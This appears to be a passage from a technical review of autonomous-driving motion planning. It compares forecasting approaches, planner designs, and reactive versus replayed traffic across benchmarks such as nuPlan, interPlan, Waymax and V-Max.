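A planner can also fail to benefit from a good forecast because it considers too few maneuvers. In *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2025) extended PDM-Closed, the rule-based planner that stays in its lane, to consider lane changes too. Its score rose from 41.9 to 63.7 out of 100 on interPlan, a set of 80 difficult scenes built from modified nuPlan recordings. Both versions forecast other cars at constant velocity. Even a perfect forecast would not have let the original planner change lanes, because lane changes were not among its options.

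The form of a forecast can also affect how well a planner drives. *Driving is a Game* compared a predictor that forecasts each car separately with one that forecasts all cars jointly, which keeps their movements consistent with one another. On nuPlan's standard test, the planner scored 89.8 with separate forecasts and 81.9 with joint ones. According to the paper, a joint forecast already settles who yields to whom, so the planner cannot seek a better outcome.

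### A merge that requires influence

The predictors in the experiments above differed mainly in how accurately they forecast movement. *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019), a paper on human-robot interaction, compared different ways of modeling a human driver.

The ego vehicle drives in the middle of three lanes. Two trucks ahead block the middle and right lanes, and a human-driven car is behind the ego vehicle, in either the middle or the left lane. The ego vehicle earns the most reward by merging into the left lane ahead of the human, who then slows to make room. Waiting for the human to pass takes longer. The human driver in this study is simulated and plans five steps ahead.

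The first planner assumes that the human pursues goals, which Swamy and colleagues call a "theory of mind". It represents the goals as a weighted sum:

human's reward = θ₁ × (distance from other cars) + θ₂ × (staying centered in the lane) + θ₃ × (forward progress) + …

Inverse reinforcement learning finds the reward weights θ that best explain the human's observed driving. The planner then predicts that the human will respond to the ego vehicle's plan with whatever actions earn the most reward.

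The second kind of planner makes no assumption about the human's goals and predicts the human's actions with a black-box neural network trained on past data. Swamy and colleagues used three sources of data: recordings of the human near a car moving at constant speed, the planner's own drives, and those drives combined with examples of the best possible driving. The last source is unrealistic because it requires knowing the best possible driving in advance.

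They also trained an RL policy with PPO, without any model of the human.

### How much data each approach needed

Swamy and colleagues first made the simulated human behave exactly as the goal-based planner assumed. That planner merged ahead of the human after seeing only recordings of the human driving alone, which contain no data on how the human reacts to other cars. The black-box planners had also seen only these recordings. More data further improved the goal-based planner's reward.

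At that stage, both kinds of planner made almost the same predictions but responded differently. A planner improves its plan by calculating how the human's path would change if the ego vehicle moved slightly differently. The black-box network was trained only on data in which the human had no one to react to, so it predicted almost no change in the human's path. The goal-based model represented the human as wanting to avoid collisions, so it predicted that the human would slow down. Two models with nearly the same displacement error can therefore lead to opposite maneuvers.

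The black-box planner did not improve with recordings of the human near a car at constant speed, because the recordings contained only mild reactions. Data from its own drives did not help either, because it began by waiting for the human to pass and so never collected an example of a human making room. Without such examples, it kept waiting. It matched the goal-based planner's reward only with examples of the best driving, and it needed about ten times as much data.

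PPO needed several orders of magnitude more data than the planners and never came close to their performance, but the comparison put it at a disadvantage. The planners had an exact model of how the cars respond to steering and acceleration, whereas PPO had to learn this as well, and Swamy and colleagues ran PPO with its default settings. The simulated human also reacts to the ego vehicle's planned path, which a policy does not produce, so the researchers had to construct one.

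### When the human breaks the assumptions

Next, Swamy and colleagues changed the human so that the goal-based planner's assumptions were wrong.

| Altered human | Difference from what the planner assumes |
|---|---|
| Obstructed view | Cannot see cars in blind spots |
| Lane prediction | Swerves away as soon as the ego vehicle angles toward the lane |
| Myopic | Plans one step ahead instead of five |
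| Nonisotropic distance | Minds cars ahead or behind more than cars alongside |
| Bounded controls | Has half the normal limits on acceleration and turning |
| Blind-spot protective | Avoids having another car in a blind spot |
| Panicking | Has the reduced limits and also stops if a car is close behind |
| Aggressive | Tries to stay in front of the ego vehicle |

The goal-based planner did better at first with all the altered humans. Given enough data, the black-box planner caught up in most cases but never overtook it. This was surprising because a network that can learn any pattern of behavior should eventually beat a model whose assumptions are false.

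A separate transfer test ran models trained on the original human with the altered humans, without retraining. The goal-based planner generally performed better here too, most clearly with humans who were slower than expected. A slower human leaves more room, so merging ahead was still the right decision, and the goal-based planner still chose it. The black-box network made poor predictions because the situations no longer resembled its training data. With the blind-spot protective and lane-prediction humans, who drove much like the original, both planners did about as well as before.

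Swamy and colleagues left PPO out of the tests with altered human drivers because it had performed so poorly with the original driver. Those tests therefore compare two kinds of traffic model inside a planner and provide no evidence on whether an RL-trained policy is more or less robust than a planner when drivers change.

### Errors that cancel

The goal-based planner did well with the aggressive human because of a wrong prediction. It predicted that this human would slow down more than they did, which made merging look better than it was. This counteracted a second error. The planner looked only a few steps ahead, so it undervalued the benefit of getting past the trucks.

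Suppose, for example, that merging ahead of the aggressive human loses 3 points within the planner's short horizon, because the cars come close, and gains 8 points later. Waiting gains nothing within the horizon and 2 points later. Merging is better overall, by 5 points to 2, but a planner with a correct forecast compares only −3 with 0 and waits. If a wrong forecast makes merging appear to gain 1 point within the horizon, the planner merges and ends up with 5 points. Correcting the forecast without extending the horizon would reduce its total from 5 points to 2.

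The earlier Frozen Lake results may have a similar explanation, since search did far better there with a model that wrongly ignored slipping. In both cases, an engineer who improves one component at a time may correct an error and get worse results.

A wrong model cannot be relied on to help. Swamy and colleagues warn that one could combine badly with a short horizon in other tasks. "Better" also means a higher reward under the formula they chose, and the maneuver was an aggressive merge in front of a driver who did not want to yield. With a heavier penalty for coming close to other cars, the same wrong forecast could have lowered the reward.

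### Where accuracy matters

Swamy and colleagues first chose another task, in which the ego vehicle comes up behind a human driver and tries to get them to move aside. They dropped it after realizing that almost any wrong prediction led to the right plan. The ego vehicle did the same thing whether the model predicted that the human would leave the lane for a good reason or a bad one.

More generally, Markkula and Dogar (2022) argue in *Models of human behavior for human-robot interaction and automated driving* that a model needs to be accurate about the aspects of human behavior that strongly affect whether an interaction succeeds, but can be rough about the rest. They consider identifying those aspects a research question in itself.

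Their simplest example is following another car. Modeling how the driver ahead judges distances or divides attention makes little difference to the car behind, as long as the modeled speeds and accelerations are typical of human driving. But real drivers sometimes react late and brake very hard. If the modeled driver never does, the car behind will not drive defensively enough.

Suppose both cars are doing 50 km/h, the gap is 5 meters, and the ego vehicle brakes at 8 m/s² after a delay of half a second. It needs 19 meters to stop. If the model assumes that the lead car never brakes harder than 3 m/s², the predicted stopping distance for that car is at least 32 meters, and the short gap seems safe. But if the lead driver reacts late to something ahead and brakes at 8 m/s², their car stops in 12 meters. The ego vehicle then has only 17 meters to stop and hits it.

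This mistake would barely change the ADE. A constant-velocity forecast of that braking car would be off by about 11 meters on average over three seconds. If this happened once in a thousand forecasts, the overall ADE would rise by about 1 centimeter. According to Bouzidi and colleagues, 8 centimeters separate the top 20 entries on the prediction leaderboard for Waymo's public dataset. A predictor could therefore miss every such emergency and still rank near the top.

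Markkula and Dogar suggest that, for simple car-following, it may be enough for a model to include rare, extreme braking with a realistic probability, without a detailed theory of why drivers brake late. Merging is more demanding, and a useful model of it probably needs drivers who have consistent goals, signal their intentions and make room for others as local custom requires. They present this list as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

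They also apply the argument to neural networks trained on human driving. Such a network may reproduce everything that matters, but its training doesn't identify what that is, so engineers have to find out before they can tell whether the network is good enough.

### Driving without forecasts

Distelzweig and colleagues tested whether prediction matters as little as these results might suggest. They ran several planners with their usual forecasts, with perfect forecasts and with none. The table gives the planners' scores out of 100 on nuPlan's standard test, where other road users repeat their recorded movements.

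| Planner | Usual forecasts | Perfect forecasts | No forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 92.8 | 93.8 | 41.1 |
| GameFormer with DIPP | 79.8 | 81.0 | 58.1 |
| DIPP | 73.4 | 74.2 | 49.6 |
| DTPP | 64.5 | 53.7 | 51.1 |

Perfect forecasts raised the scores of three of the planners by about one point, while removing forecasts lowered them by between 22 and 52 points. A rough forecast therefore helps a lot, but further accuracy adds little in these scenes, most of which involve ordinary driving with little interaction.

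DTPP drove worse with perfect forecasts. In one scene, it avoided a pedestrian when it used its own inaccurate forecast but hit the pedestrian when given the pedestrian's true path. This may be because the learned formula DTPP uses to score its plans had adapted to the flaws in its usual forecasts. A similar effect may exaggerate the harm from removing forecasts, because a network trained with forecasts receives an unfamiliar input without them. However, PDM-Closed has no such network, and its performance fell the most when forecasts were removed.

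The harder interPlan scenes require the most interaction, and other cars in them react to the ego vehicle. In these scenes, perfect forecasts lowered DIPP's score from 21.3 to 12.9 and DTPP's from 37.3 to 25.1. Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that current planners make poor use of forecasts.

A planner designed to use forecasts interactively can do better. The planner in *Driving is a Game* starts with separate forecasts and repeatedly adjusts them to allow for how each driver would respond to the others. In lane changes among cars controlled by a network trained on human driving, it scored 70.0, compared with 63.4 for a planner that chose from the same kinds of maneuver but assumed constant velocity. On the standard test with the same kind of traffic, it scored slightly lower than the constant-velocity planner, 87.4 against 88.5. Modeling reactions helped where the maneuver depended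 on them, which fits the sensitivity argument.

### Predictions inside a trained policy

A trained policy's network may also contain information about where other cars are going. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for this information in a network trained to drive by imitation, another trained to drive by RL with PPO, and SMART, a network that predicts the movements of many road users at once.

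Their main tool was a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a specific fact from a network's internal values. They divided the area around the ego vehicle into 64 squares and trained probes to predict which square a nearby car would occupy one to four seconds later. The probes were more accurate when given the networks' internal values than when given the raw inputs, so the networks had learned something about future movement.

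That information often came too late. In the runs that ended in a collision, the imitation policy's signal for the area around the ego vehicle became strong only in the last second. The RL policy showed a similar pattern, but it crashed so rarely that there were few cases to examine.

Jeon and colleagues then altered the internal values that represented another car's future position and used a second probe to check whether the ego vehicle's planned path changed. The path changed in 36 of 59 cases for the imitation policy, 37 of 58 for the RL policy and 40 of 64 for SMART. When they replaced a wrong prediction with the correct one, the plan often improved. In other cases, the plan had already been reasonable despite the wrong prediction.

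This is evidence that internal predictions influence a policy's decisions, and that engineers can partly read and change those predictions. The evidence for RL is weaker than it looks from the totals, because only 5 of the 58 cases involved correcting a mistake. In the other 53, Jeon and colleagues introduced a false conflict to see whether the policy would avoid it. Another limitation is that the second probe measured changes in the planned path, not in actual driving.

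In another test, Jeon and colleagues removed other cars from the scenes at random. When the ego vehicle was alone, both the imitation policy and the RL policy left the road more often and made less progress toward their goals, even though they had no cars to avoid. Jeon and colleagues attribute this to training data that consists mostly of scenes with several vehicles. The policies had come to depend on other traffic, even where it should not have affected their driving. The effect was weaker in policies trained on more scenes.

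## Policies trained among yielding cars and tested among recorded ones

Jeon and colleagues disturbed their trained policies by removing the other cars. In *Waymax*, Fu, Gulino and colleagues (2023) instead kept the cars and varied whether they braked for the policy. They trained policies in each of two kinds of traffic and tested them in both. In the worst of the four combinations, the policy collided in a quarter of the scenes.

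### Recorded scenes with two kinds of driver

Waymax is a simulator from the automated-driving company Waymo and Google DeepMind. Its scenes come from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of more than 100,000 nine-second recordings of city driving. The first second of a recording provides the starting conditions, and the simulation then runs for 8 seconds in steps of 0.1 seconds. The policy under test drives Waymo's car.

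The other cars either repeat their recorded motion or react to the ego vehicle. In the reactive mode, each car keeps to its recorded path, but the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) sets its speed. If the ego vehicle stops across the entrance to an intersection, IDM cars stop short of the ego vehicle, while replayed cars drive into it.

The policy was a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network trained by Q-learning. Its actions were combinations of acceleration and steering. Training ran for 30 million steps, or about 830 hours of simulated driving, with this reward at each step:

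reward = −1 if the car is in a collision, −1 if it is off the road, otherwise 0

This formula does not reward progress or penalize speeding. The resulting policies drove 1.8 to 2.2 times as far among IDM cars as the recorded driver did.

Fu and colleagues trained three networks in each kind of traffic and tested them in both. The table gives the average share of scenes with a collision.

| | Tested on log replay | Tested among IDM cars |
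|---|---|---|
| Trained on log replay | 8.67% | 4.91% |
| Trained among IDM cars | 25.15% | 6.50% |

Fu and colleagues believe the policy exploits the IDM cars. Because those cars stop to avoid a collision, the policy has less incentive to learn to avoid one itself.

The reward formula shows how this could happen. Suppose the ego vehicle can either pull out in front of an approaching car or wait. If the other car is replayed, pulling out causes a collision and earns a reward of −1, while waiting earns 0. If it is an IDM car that can stop in time, both actions earn 0, so training does not favor waiting and the policy may settle on either. A policy that always pulls out can therefore be optimal among IDM cars but dangerous among cars that do not yield.

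The table shows that the IDM-trained policies collided more often among IDM cars than the replay-trained ones did, 6.50% against 4.91%. Simple overfitting does not explain this, because policies that had merely specialized in IDM traffic should do best there. The IDM-trained policies had therefore not found the best policy even for their own training traffic. Perhaps collisions were too rare in training for the policies to learn much from them, since a penalty was the only feedback they received.

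### How much of the 25% is the policy's fault

The paper describes the IDM-trained policy's collision rate as more than four times higher on replay than among IDM cars, but the two rates, 25.15% and 6.50%, give a ratio of 3.9. That ratio compares two different tests, and some replay collisions are artifacts because replayed cars cannot brake to avoid them. On the replay test alone, the comparison is 25.15% against 8.67%, a ratio of 2.9.

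Even that ratio may be too high. Switching the test from IDM cars to replay added 3.8 percentage points to the replay-trained policy's collision rate and 18.7 points to the IDM-trained policy's. If artifacts added the same 3.8 points to both, the training traffic would account for about 15 of the 18.7 points. But the number of artifacts depends on how a policy drives, and the replay-trained policy has had millions of chances to learn to avoid replayed cars.

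Later results from the same simulator suggest that policies do learn this. *V-Max* (Charraut, Tournaire and colleagues, 2025) added RL tools to Waymax and compared several ways of driving among replayed cars. It separated collisions that the ego vehicle caused from unavoidable ones, such as being hit from behind. The last column below is calculated from the paper's two rates.

| Method | Collisions | At-fault collisions | Share not at fault |
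|---|---|---|---|
| IDM as the planner | 7.50% | 3.25% | 57% |
| PDM-Closed | 4.70% | 1.11% | 76% |
| Behavior cloning | 13.14% | 4.49% | 66% |
| SAC | 1.74% | 1.17% | 33% |
| SAC with behavior cloning | 2.16% | 1.46% | 32% |
| PPO | 7.81% | 5.57% | 29% |

The policies in the last three rows were trained with RL among replayed cars, and other vehicles caused only about 30% of their collisions, compared with 57% to 76% for the methods without such training. PDM-Closed, the rule-based planner from earlier sections, collided almost three times as often as the SAC policy but was at fault slightly less often. The RL policies seem to have learned to avoid being hit by cars that never brake for them. Some of that skill is useless or even harmful on a real road, where slowing down in front of another driver is usually safe.

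The IDM-trained policy in the 2023 experiment had no such practice. Waymax counts any overlap between two vehicles as a collision, whoever caused it, so it is impossible to tell from the published rates how much this mattered. As a rough illustration, if other cars caused 57% to 76% of the IDM-trained policy's collisions on replay and 30% of the replay-trained policy's, the at-fault collision rates would be 6% to 11% for the IDM-trained policy and about 6% for the replay-trained one. The increase in at-fault collisions from training among IDM cars could therefore be anywhere from negligible to nearly 100%.

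There is better evidence that a gap remains when only at-fault collisions are counted. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* measured these collisions for a PPO policy trained by self-play. The rate was lowest in the policy's own training traffic, considerably higher in every other kind of traffic, and highest on log replay. It also rose among IDM cars, which do brake, so replay artifacts cannot explain the whole pattern.

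Charraut and colleagues point out that Waymax's IDM cars, by default, drive straight on after reaching the end of their recorded path, whatever the shape of the road. A parked car has no path to follow, so it sets off in a straight line immediately. Charraut and colleagues found this so unrealistic that they left the reactive mode out of their experiments. If the 2023 experiment used the same defaults, its policies were trained among parked cars that pulled away and then tested among parked cars that stayed still. That would cause collisions on replay for a reason unrelated to yielding.

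Similar problems affect tests among IDM cars. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) examined 56 failures of its policies in Waymax's IDM traffic. In 20% of them, a vehicle appeared in front of or inside the ego vehicle. In another 14%, the policy hit a vehicle that braked ahead of it or came from the side, which is closer to the behavior Fu and colleagues had in mind.

### Better policies and other recordings

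The DQN policies were meant to demonstrate the simulator, and Fu and colleagues expected that others could improve on them considerably. The SAC policy in V-Max did so two years later. After 36 hours of training on one graphics processor, it completed 97.4% of scenes without colliding, leaving the road or running a red light. Its collision rate on replay was 1.74%, a fifth of the DQN's 8.67%. Nobody has published the cross-test for a policy this good, so it is unclear whether the performance of a stronger policy trained among IDM cars would drop as much on replay. Some newer papers at least test in both kinds of traffic, including *CorrectionPlanner* (2026), which describes an RL planner.

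Charraut and colleagues ran a different cross-test, in which all the traffic was recorded but the recordings came from different places. They trained policies on Waymo's data, nuPlan's data, or both.

| Trained on | Success on Waymo data | Collisions on Waymo data | Success on nuPlan | Collisions on nuPlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo data | 97.3% | 1.8% | 87.7% | 1.9% |
| nuPlan | 76.8% | 7.3% | 95.3% | 2.3% |
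| Both | 96.2% | 2.5% | 95.4% | 2.0% |

On Waymo's data, the policy trained on nuPlan collided four times as often as the policy trained on Waymo's data. On nuPlan, the two policies collided at nearly the same rate. In both cases, most of the drop in success came from failures other than collisions. Collisions and road departures account for only 8.6 of the nuPlan policy's 23.2 percentage points of failure on Waymo's data. The rest must be red-light violations, the only other way to fail. Switching datasets changes the roads, the signals and the data format as well as the drivers, so a drop in success does not by itself measure the effect of a wrong assumption about other drivers.

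Training on both datasets nearly closed the gap. The combined policy was within about one percentage point of the specialist on each.

Charraut and colleagues also disturbed the ego vehicle's starting movement. Success fell from 97.4% to 94.5% for SAC, from 93.5% to 91.5% for PDM-Closed, and from 84.6% to 35.2% for behavior cloning. The RL policy and the rule-based planner, which simulates its options while driving, recovered about equally well. This supports the earlier point that policies trained by imitation perform badly in unfamiliar states, but the other cars were the same as before.

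### Whether training traffic should react

Fu and colleagues concluded that interactive traffic makes it harder to train an effective policy. Later studies disagree about this, partly because they model the reacting cars differently.

*CarPlanner* (2025) found the same effect with a learned traffic model in place of IDM. Its RL planner did better on nearly every measure after training in traffic that did not respond. With responsive traffic, the planner assumed pedestrians would yield and tried to drive on. The paper attributes the difference to priority, since road users who never respond effectively have the right of way over the ego vehicle, while responsive ones negotiate with it as equals.

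*Plan-R1* (2025) reports the opposite. It trained a planner to imitate recorded driving and then improved it with RL. Replayed traffic had limited benefit in the RL stage because it lacked realistic interaction. In *MAPLE* (2026), reactive traffic also helped: raising the number of reacting vehicles in training from zero to eight improved the success rate by up to 4.8 percentage points in a closed-loop test. The gain was smaller in *SimScale* (2025), where simulated training scenes with reactive cars produced a score of 44.4, against 43.7 for scenes without them, even though there were fewer reactive scenes.

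*Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* reports the largest gain, a reduction in collisions of up to 79.5% in dense traffic from reactive closed-loop training. This result is harder to interpret because the baseline was trained open-loop, so the figure combines the benefits of reactive cars and of training on the consequences of the ego vehicle's own mistakes. Some of the surrounding cars also stayed on their recorded paths during training, so the policy was trained among some cars that brake in response to it and some that do not.

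Sometimes the reward determines whether the other cars in training react to the ego vehicle or replay their recorded motion. *DriveMLP* (2026) scores its policy at every step against the path of the recorded human driver, who was responding to what the other cars did at the time. If those cars reacted to the ego vehicle and moved differently, the recorded path might no longer be a good one to follow, so the developers chose replay.

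### Learned simulators

Cars controlled by a traffic model trained on human driving might brake more realistically than replayed cars or IDM cars. Such a model, often called a world model, can generate the movements of every road user in a scene step by step.

*Beyond Simulation* (Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these networks are suitable for training a driving policy. Developers usually rank the networks by having each one move every road user, including the ego vehicle. In training, however, the policy drives the ego vehicle and the network controls only the others.

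In one scene from Schofield and colleagues, the ego vehicle approaches a traffic light with another car behind it. When the network controls both cars, they drive through the intersection one after the other, and the scene looks realistic. In the recording, the human driver stopped as the light turned yellow. When the ego vehicle repeated the recording, the simulated car behind failed to slow down and ran into it. The simulation failed because the network had learned to drive cars among others that it also controlled, and had little training with a car that it did not control.

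A policy trained in this simulator would receive a penalty for stopping at a yellow light. The IDM problem is the reverse, since there the policy receives no penalty for relying on other drivers to brake.

To find such failures, Schofield and colleagues used the realism score from a Waymo competition for simulated traffic. The score compares simulated speeds, distances, collisions and other quantities with the recorded ones. The researchers computed it twice for each scene, once with the network moving everyone and once with the ego vehicle repeating its recorded motion. Their two new metrics are the changes in realism between these runs, one for the whole scene and one for everyone except the ego vehicle.

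Schofield and colleagues score each simulation both with and without the ego vehicle. The ego vehicle's replayed movements match the recording perfectly, which raises the score for the whole scene and can hide a problem elsewhere. But only the whole-scene score reflects collisions with the ego vehicle, so both scores are necessary. A simulation counts as confused if either score falls by more than 0.05 when the ego vehicle follows its recording instead of being moved by the network. For example, a simulation whose score falls from 0.70 to 0.62 counts as confused.

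They tested three networks on 4,393 scenes.

| Network | Realism | Confused scenes |
|---|---|---|
| TrafficBots V1.5 | 0.662 | 16.7% |
| GUMP | 0.702 | 35.6% |
| SMART | 0.746 | 0.6% |

GUMP was more realistic than TrafficBots by the usual score but became confused twice as often, so the competition's ranking is a poor guide to which network would make a good training environment. The problem is also worse among road users who directly affect the ego vehicle's behavior. For TrafficBots, the average change in realism was 68% larger among them than among the road users the competition normally scores.

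SMART was almost unaffected. Schofield and colleagues attribute this to its training, in which it predicts each next movement from recorded positions. The other two networks trained on scenes they had generated, in which they controlled every car.

The proposed remedy is control dropout. During training, each road user has a 10% chance of following its recording instead of the network's output, so the network trains among road users it does not control. For TrafficBots, this reduced the share of confused scenes from 16.7% to 7.2%, while realism fell only slightly, from 0.662 to 0.655.

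The test was mild, because the ego vehicle always drove as a competent human had. A policy early in RL training swerves, stops for no reason and drives at other cars, and a network trained on recordings has had almost no examples of that. Schofield and colleagues also did not train a policy in any of these simulators, so they have not shown that control dropout produces better driving.

SMART can still be unsuitable for training a policy despite its low confusion rate. *RLFTSim* (2026) gives examples in which a small version of SMART generates rear-end crashes, collisions with pedestrians and right-of-way violations. Further RL training removed these errors from the examples shown. A policy that trains among cars that make these errors may be penalized for collisions it did not cause, and Schofield and colleagues expect it to respond by driving too cautiously or avoiding other cars.

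### Moving a policy out of its learned world

Some systems learn a world model together with a policy that uses the model's predictions to drive. In *AdaWM*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2025) studied how such a pair performs on new tasks. Their main system learned to turn right in moderate traffic in the CARLA driving simulator and succeeded in 68% of attempts. They then tested it on four other tasks, with and without an hour of further training.

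| New task | No further training | Policy only | World model only | Whichever fits worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout, moderate traffic | 40% | 72% | 60% | 82% |
| Right turn, dense traffic, another town | 32% | 63% | 48% | 66% |
| Left turn, moderate traffic | 28% | 61% | 68% | 72% |
| Left turn, dense traffic | 35% | 61% | 63% | 70% |

Wang and colleagues prove an upper bound on the performance lost when the world model mispredicts a new situation or the policy chooses actions that suited only the old one. Their method estimates both mismatches at each step and updates the part with the larger weighted mismatch. It had the highest success rate on all four tasks. Updating only the policy worked better than updating only the world model for the roundabout and the right turn, but worse for the left turns, so neither part was always the main problem.

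Unlike a DQN policy, a system of this kind has a separate world model of traffic that engineers can retrain. But when Wang and colleagues updated only the world model, the mismatch in the policy grew, because the policy had adapted to the old predictions. Similarly, the planner DTPP in the previous section drove worse when it received perfect forecasts.

It is uncertain how much of the initial loss came from unfamiliar traffic. The two left turns took place in the same town and differed only in traffic density, and without further training the system succeeded slightly more often in the denser traffic. Its success rate fell by 40 percentage points when the task changed from a right turn to a left turn in the same moderate traffic. The loss therefore seems to have come more from the new maneuver than from the additional cars. None of the four tasks changed only the other drivers' behavior.

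## Planner rankings under rule-based and learned traffic

Many of the scores in earlier sections come from nuPlan, a benchmark whose reactive cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). A planner may score well there because it drives well or because it suits IDM. In late 2025, two research groups tried to distinguish these explanations by replacing IDM with networks trained on human driving. Both found that scores changed, but they disagreed about which planners had benefited from IDM.

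### How nuPlan scores a drive

Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, describe the benchmark. It contains 1,282 hours of human driving. Each closed-loop test starts from a recorded moment, and the planner then drives the ego vehicle for 15 seconds. The drive receives this score, usually multiplied by 100:

score = (product of four penalty factors) × (5 × time to collision + 5 × progress + 4 × speed limit + 2 × comfort) / 16

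Every measure lies between 0 and 1. The time-to-collision measure drops if the ego vehicle comes close to hitting something, and the progress measure compares how far the ego vehicle travels along the route with how far the recorded driver went. The penalty factors equal 1 unless the ego vehicle causes a collision, leaves the drivable area, drives against traffic or hardly moves. In those cases they usually reduce the whole score to 0.

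Suppose the ego vehicle stays behind a slow truck, covers 60% of the recorded distance, and gets full marks for everything else. It scores 87.5. If passing the truck scores 100 when it works and 0 when it causes a crash, passing raises the expected score only if it works more than 87.5% of the time. The formula therefore makes staying in the lane a good default, although a crash risk anywhere near 12.5% would be unacceptable on a real road.

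In reactive tests, the IDM cars start at their recorded positions and speeds and follow the center of their lanes. Pedestrians and cyclists still repeat their recorded movements.

### A planner that fits its benchmark

The rule-based planner PDM-Closed is a small online search. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, describe how it works:

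1. It finds the center line of its lane and forecasts that all other road users will keep their present speed and direction.
2. It generates 15 candidate paths by running IDM with five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit, at three lateral positions: on the center line and 1 meter to either side.
3. It simulates 4 seconds of each candidate with the same controller and vehicle model that nuPlan uses.
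4. It scores the candidates with a formula that closely resembles nuPlan's and picks the best.
5. If even the best one leads to a predicted collision within 2 seconds, it brakes hard.

On Val14, a standard set of 1,118 scenes, PDM-Closed scored 92 among IDM cars and 93 in log replay. Plain IDM scored 77 and 76 when it drove the ego vehicle. The best learned planner in the comparison scored 72 and 73.

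The 2023 nuPlan challenge averaged these two scores with an open-loop score. PDM-Closed gets only 42 on the open-loop score, which would have given it an average of about 76, well below the runner-up's 87. An early version of PDM-Hybrid won with a score of 90, beating 24 other teams. PDM-Hybrid adds a network to PDM-Closed that adjusts the planned path beyond the first 2 seconds. nuPlan's controller uses only those first 2 seconds, so the network raised the open-loop score while the car drove as it would with PDM-Closed alone.

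Several of PDM-Closed's assumptions match the simulator exactly or almost exactly. Its scoring formula is nearly the same as nuPlan's, and it uses the simulator's own model of the ego vehicle. Dauner and colleagues explain that nuPlan's controller sometimes drifts off the planned path, which lowers the score even of the recorded human drive. PDM-Closed allows for this drift because it simulates the same controller. It cannot change lanes, but this lowers its score only slightly because few nuPlan scenes require a lane change.

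PDM-Closed's constant-velocity forecasts suit IDM cars, which hold their lanes, but the planner did equally well among replayed human drivers, so a match with IDM cannot explain its success. Missing forecasts may still matter less among IDM cars. When Dauner and colleagues removed the forecasts, the score among IDM cars fell only from 92 to 86, whereas Distelzweig and colleagues found that it fell to 41 in log replay. The two teams may have removed the forecasts in different ways, but this gap would be expected if IDM cars brake for a planner that does not account for them.

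Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024), in *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, examined the 51 scenes in Val14 where PDM-Closed scored below 60. In 20 of them, the simulator had started the ego vehicle off the road or too close to an obstacle, or had made an object appear right in front of it. In 8, IDM cars did something dangerous, such as running a red light. Another 4 were collisions at merges, where IDM cars ignored the ego vehicle because it was still in the neighboring lane. Six were collisions with replayed pedestrians. Only 13 were basic planning errors, so most of PDM-Closed's remaining failures on Val14 have little to do with planning.

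### Thirteen planners among SMART cars

In *When Planners Meet Reality*, Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025) replaced the IDM cars with SMART, the traffic network that became confused least often in Schofield and colleagues' tests. Hagedorn's team trained a version with 7 million parameters on 150,000 nuPlan scenes. Every half second, it picks each vehicle's most probable next movement from a vocabulary of 1,024.

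SMART cars change lanes, make U-turns, stop at the roadside and respond to vehicles in the next lane. Over 8 seconds, they were on average 0.75 meters from the recorded positions, compared with 9.6 meters for IDM cars. However, they always choose the most likely movement, which probably makes them more predictable than people.

Hagedorn and colleagues tested 13 planners and the recorded human drive, in which the ego vehicle repeats the human's path whatever the other cars do. They used Val14 and Test14-hard. Test14-hard has 280 scenes, made up of the 20 scenes out of 100 on which PDM-Closed had scored worst in each of 14 scene types.

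Two planners in the table, PlanTF and Diffusion Planner, are trained by imitation. PlanTF is a transformer network. Diffusion Planner, introduced in *Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving with Flexible Guidance* (2025), turns random noise into a path step by step. PLUTO is a hybrid that proposes paths with an imitation-trained network and chooses among them with PDM-Closed's scoring. CaRL is an RL policy trained with PPO.

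| Planner | Val14, replay | Val14, IDM | Val14, SMART | Hard set, IDM | Hard set, SMART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human drive | 94 | 80 | 76 | 69 | 64 |
| IDM (rules) | 76 | 77 | 77 | 62 | 55 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 93 | 93 | 89 | 76 | 74 |
| PLUTO (hybrid) | 93 | 87 | 84 | 76 | 69 |
| PlanTF (imitation) | 85 | 77 | 72 | 59 | 58 |
| Diffusion Planner (imitation) | 90 | 83 | 78 | 68 | 63 |
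| CaRL (RL) | 94 | 93 | 90 | 85 | 82 |

Twelve of the 13 planners scored lower among SMART cars than among IDM cars on Val14, and 11 did on the hard set. Hagedorn and colleagues conclude that IDM traffic makes planners look better than they are. That is plausible, but the driving errors that *RLFTSim* documents in SMART could also have lowered the scores.

They also conclude that imitation-trained planners lose more points in simple scenes and rule-based planners lose more in hard ones. Imitation-trained planners lost an average of 5.2 points on Val14 and 2.8 on the hard set, while rule-based planners lost 2.0 and 4.5. But only two planners were rule-based, and their larger average loss on the hard set came from plain IDM, which lost 7 points there. The other, PDM-Closed, showed the opposite pattern, losing 4 points on Val14 and 2 on the hard set.

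The rankings also changed little between IDM and SMART traffic. On both sets, only planners with similar scores swapped places, such as PlanTF and plain IDM on the hard set.

Changes were larger within particular kinds of scene. In lane changes and turns, scores fell less than elsewhere or rose, and switching to SMART traffic raised the IDM planner's score by up to 12%. One reason is that a SMART car may make room before the ego vehicle enters its lane, whereas when IDM drives both cars, neither responds to the other until they share a lane.

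Hagedorn and colleagues credit closed-loop training with the best and most stable driving. CaRL scored highest on both sets, by 8 points on the hard one, but their own figures show that it was not the most stable. Three planners lost fewer points than CaRL on Val14, and five lost fewer on the hard set. CaRL was the only RL policy in the comparison, so its lead may owe as much to its design as to RL.

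### Gradual and abrupt failure

Hallgarten and colleagues built interPlan to test what Val14 leaves out. Thirty of its 80 scenes require lane changes, in low-, medium- or high-density traffic. In the original version, the other cars follow IDM, but some brake as soon as the ego vehicle enters their lane and others only once it has fully merged. interPlan adds one measure to nuPlan's score, the share of required lane changes that the ego vehicle completes.

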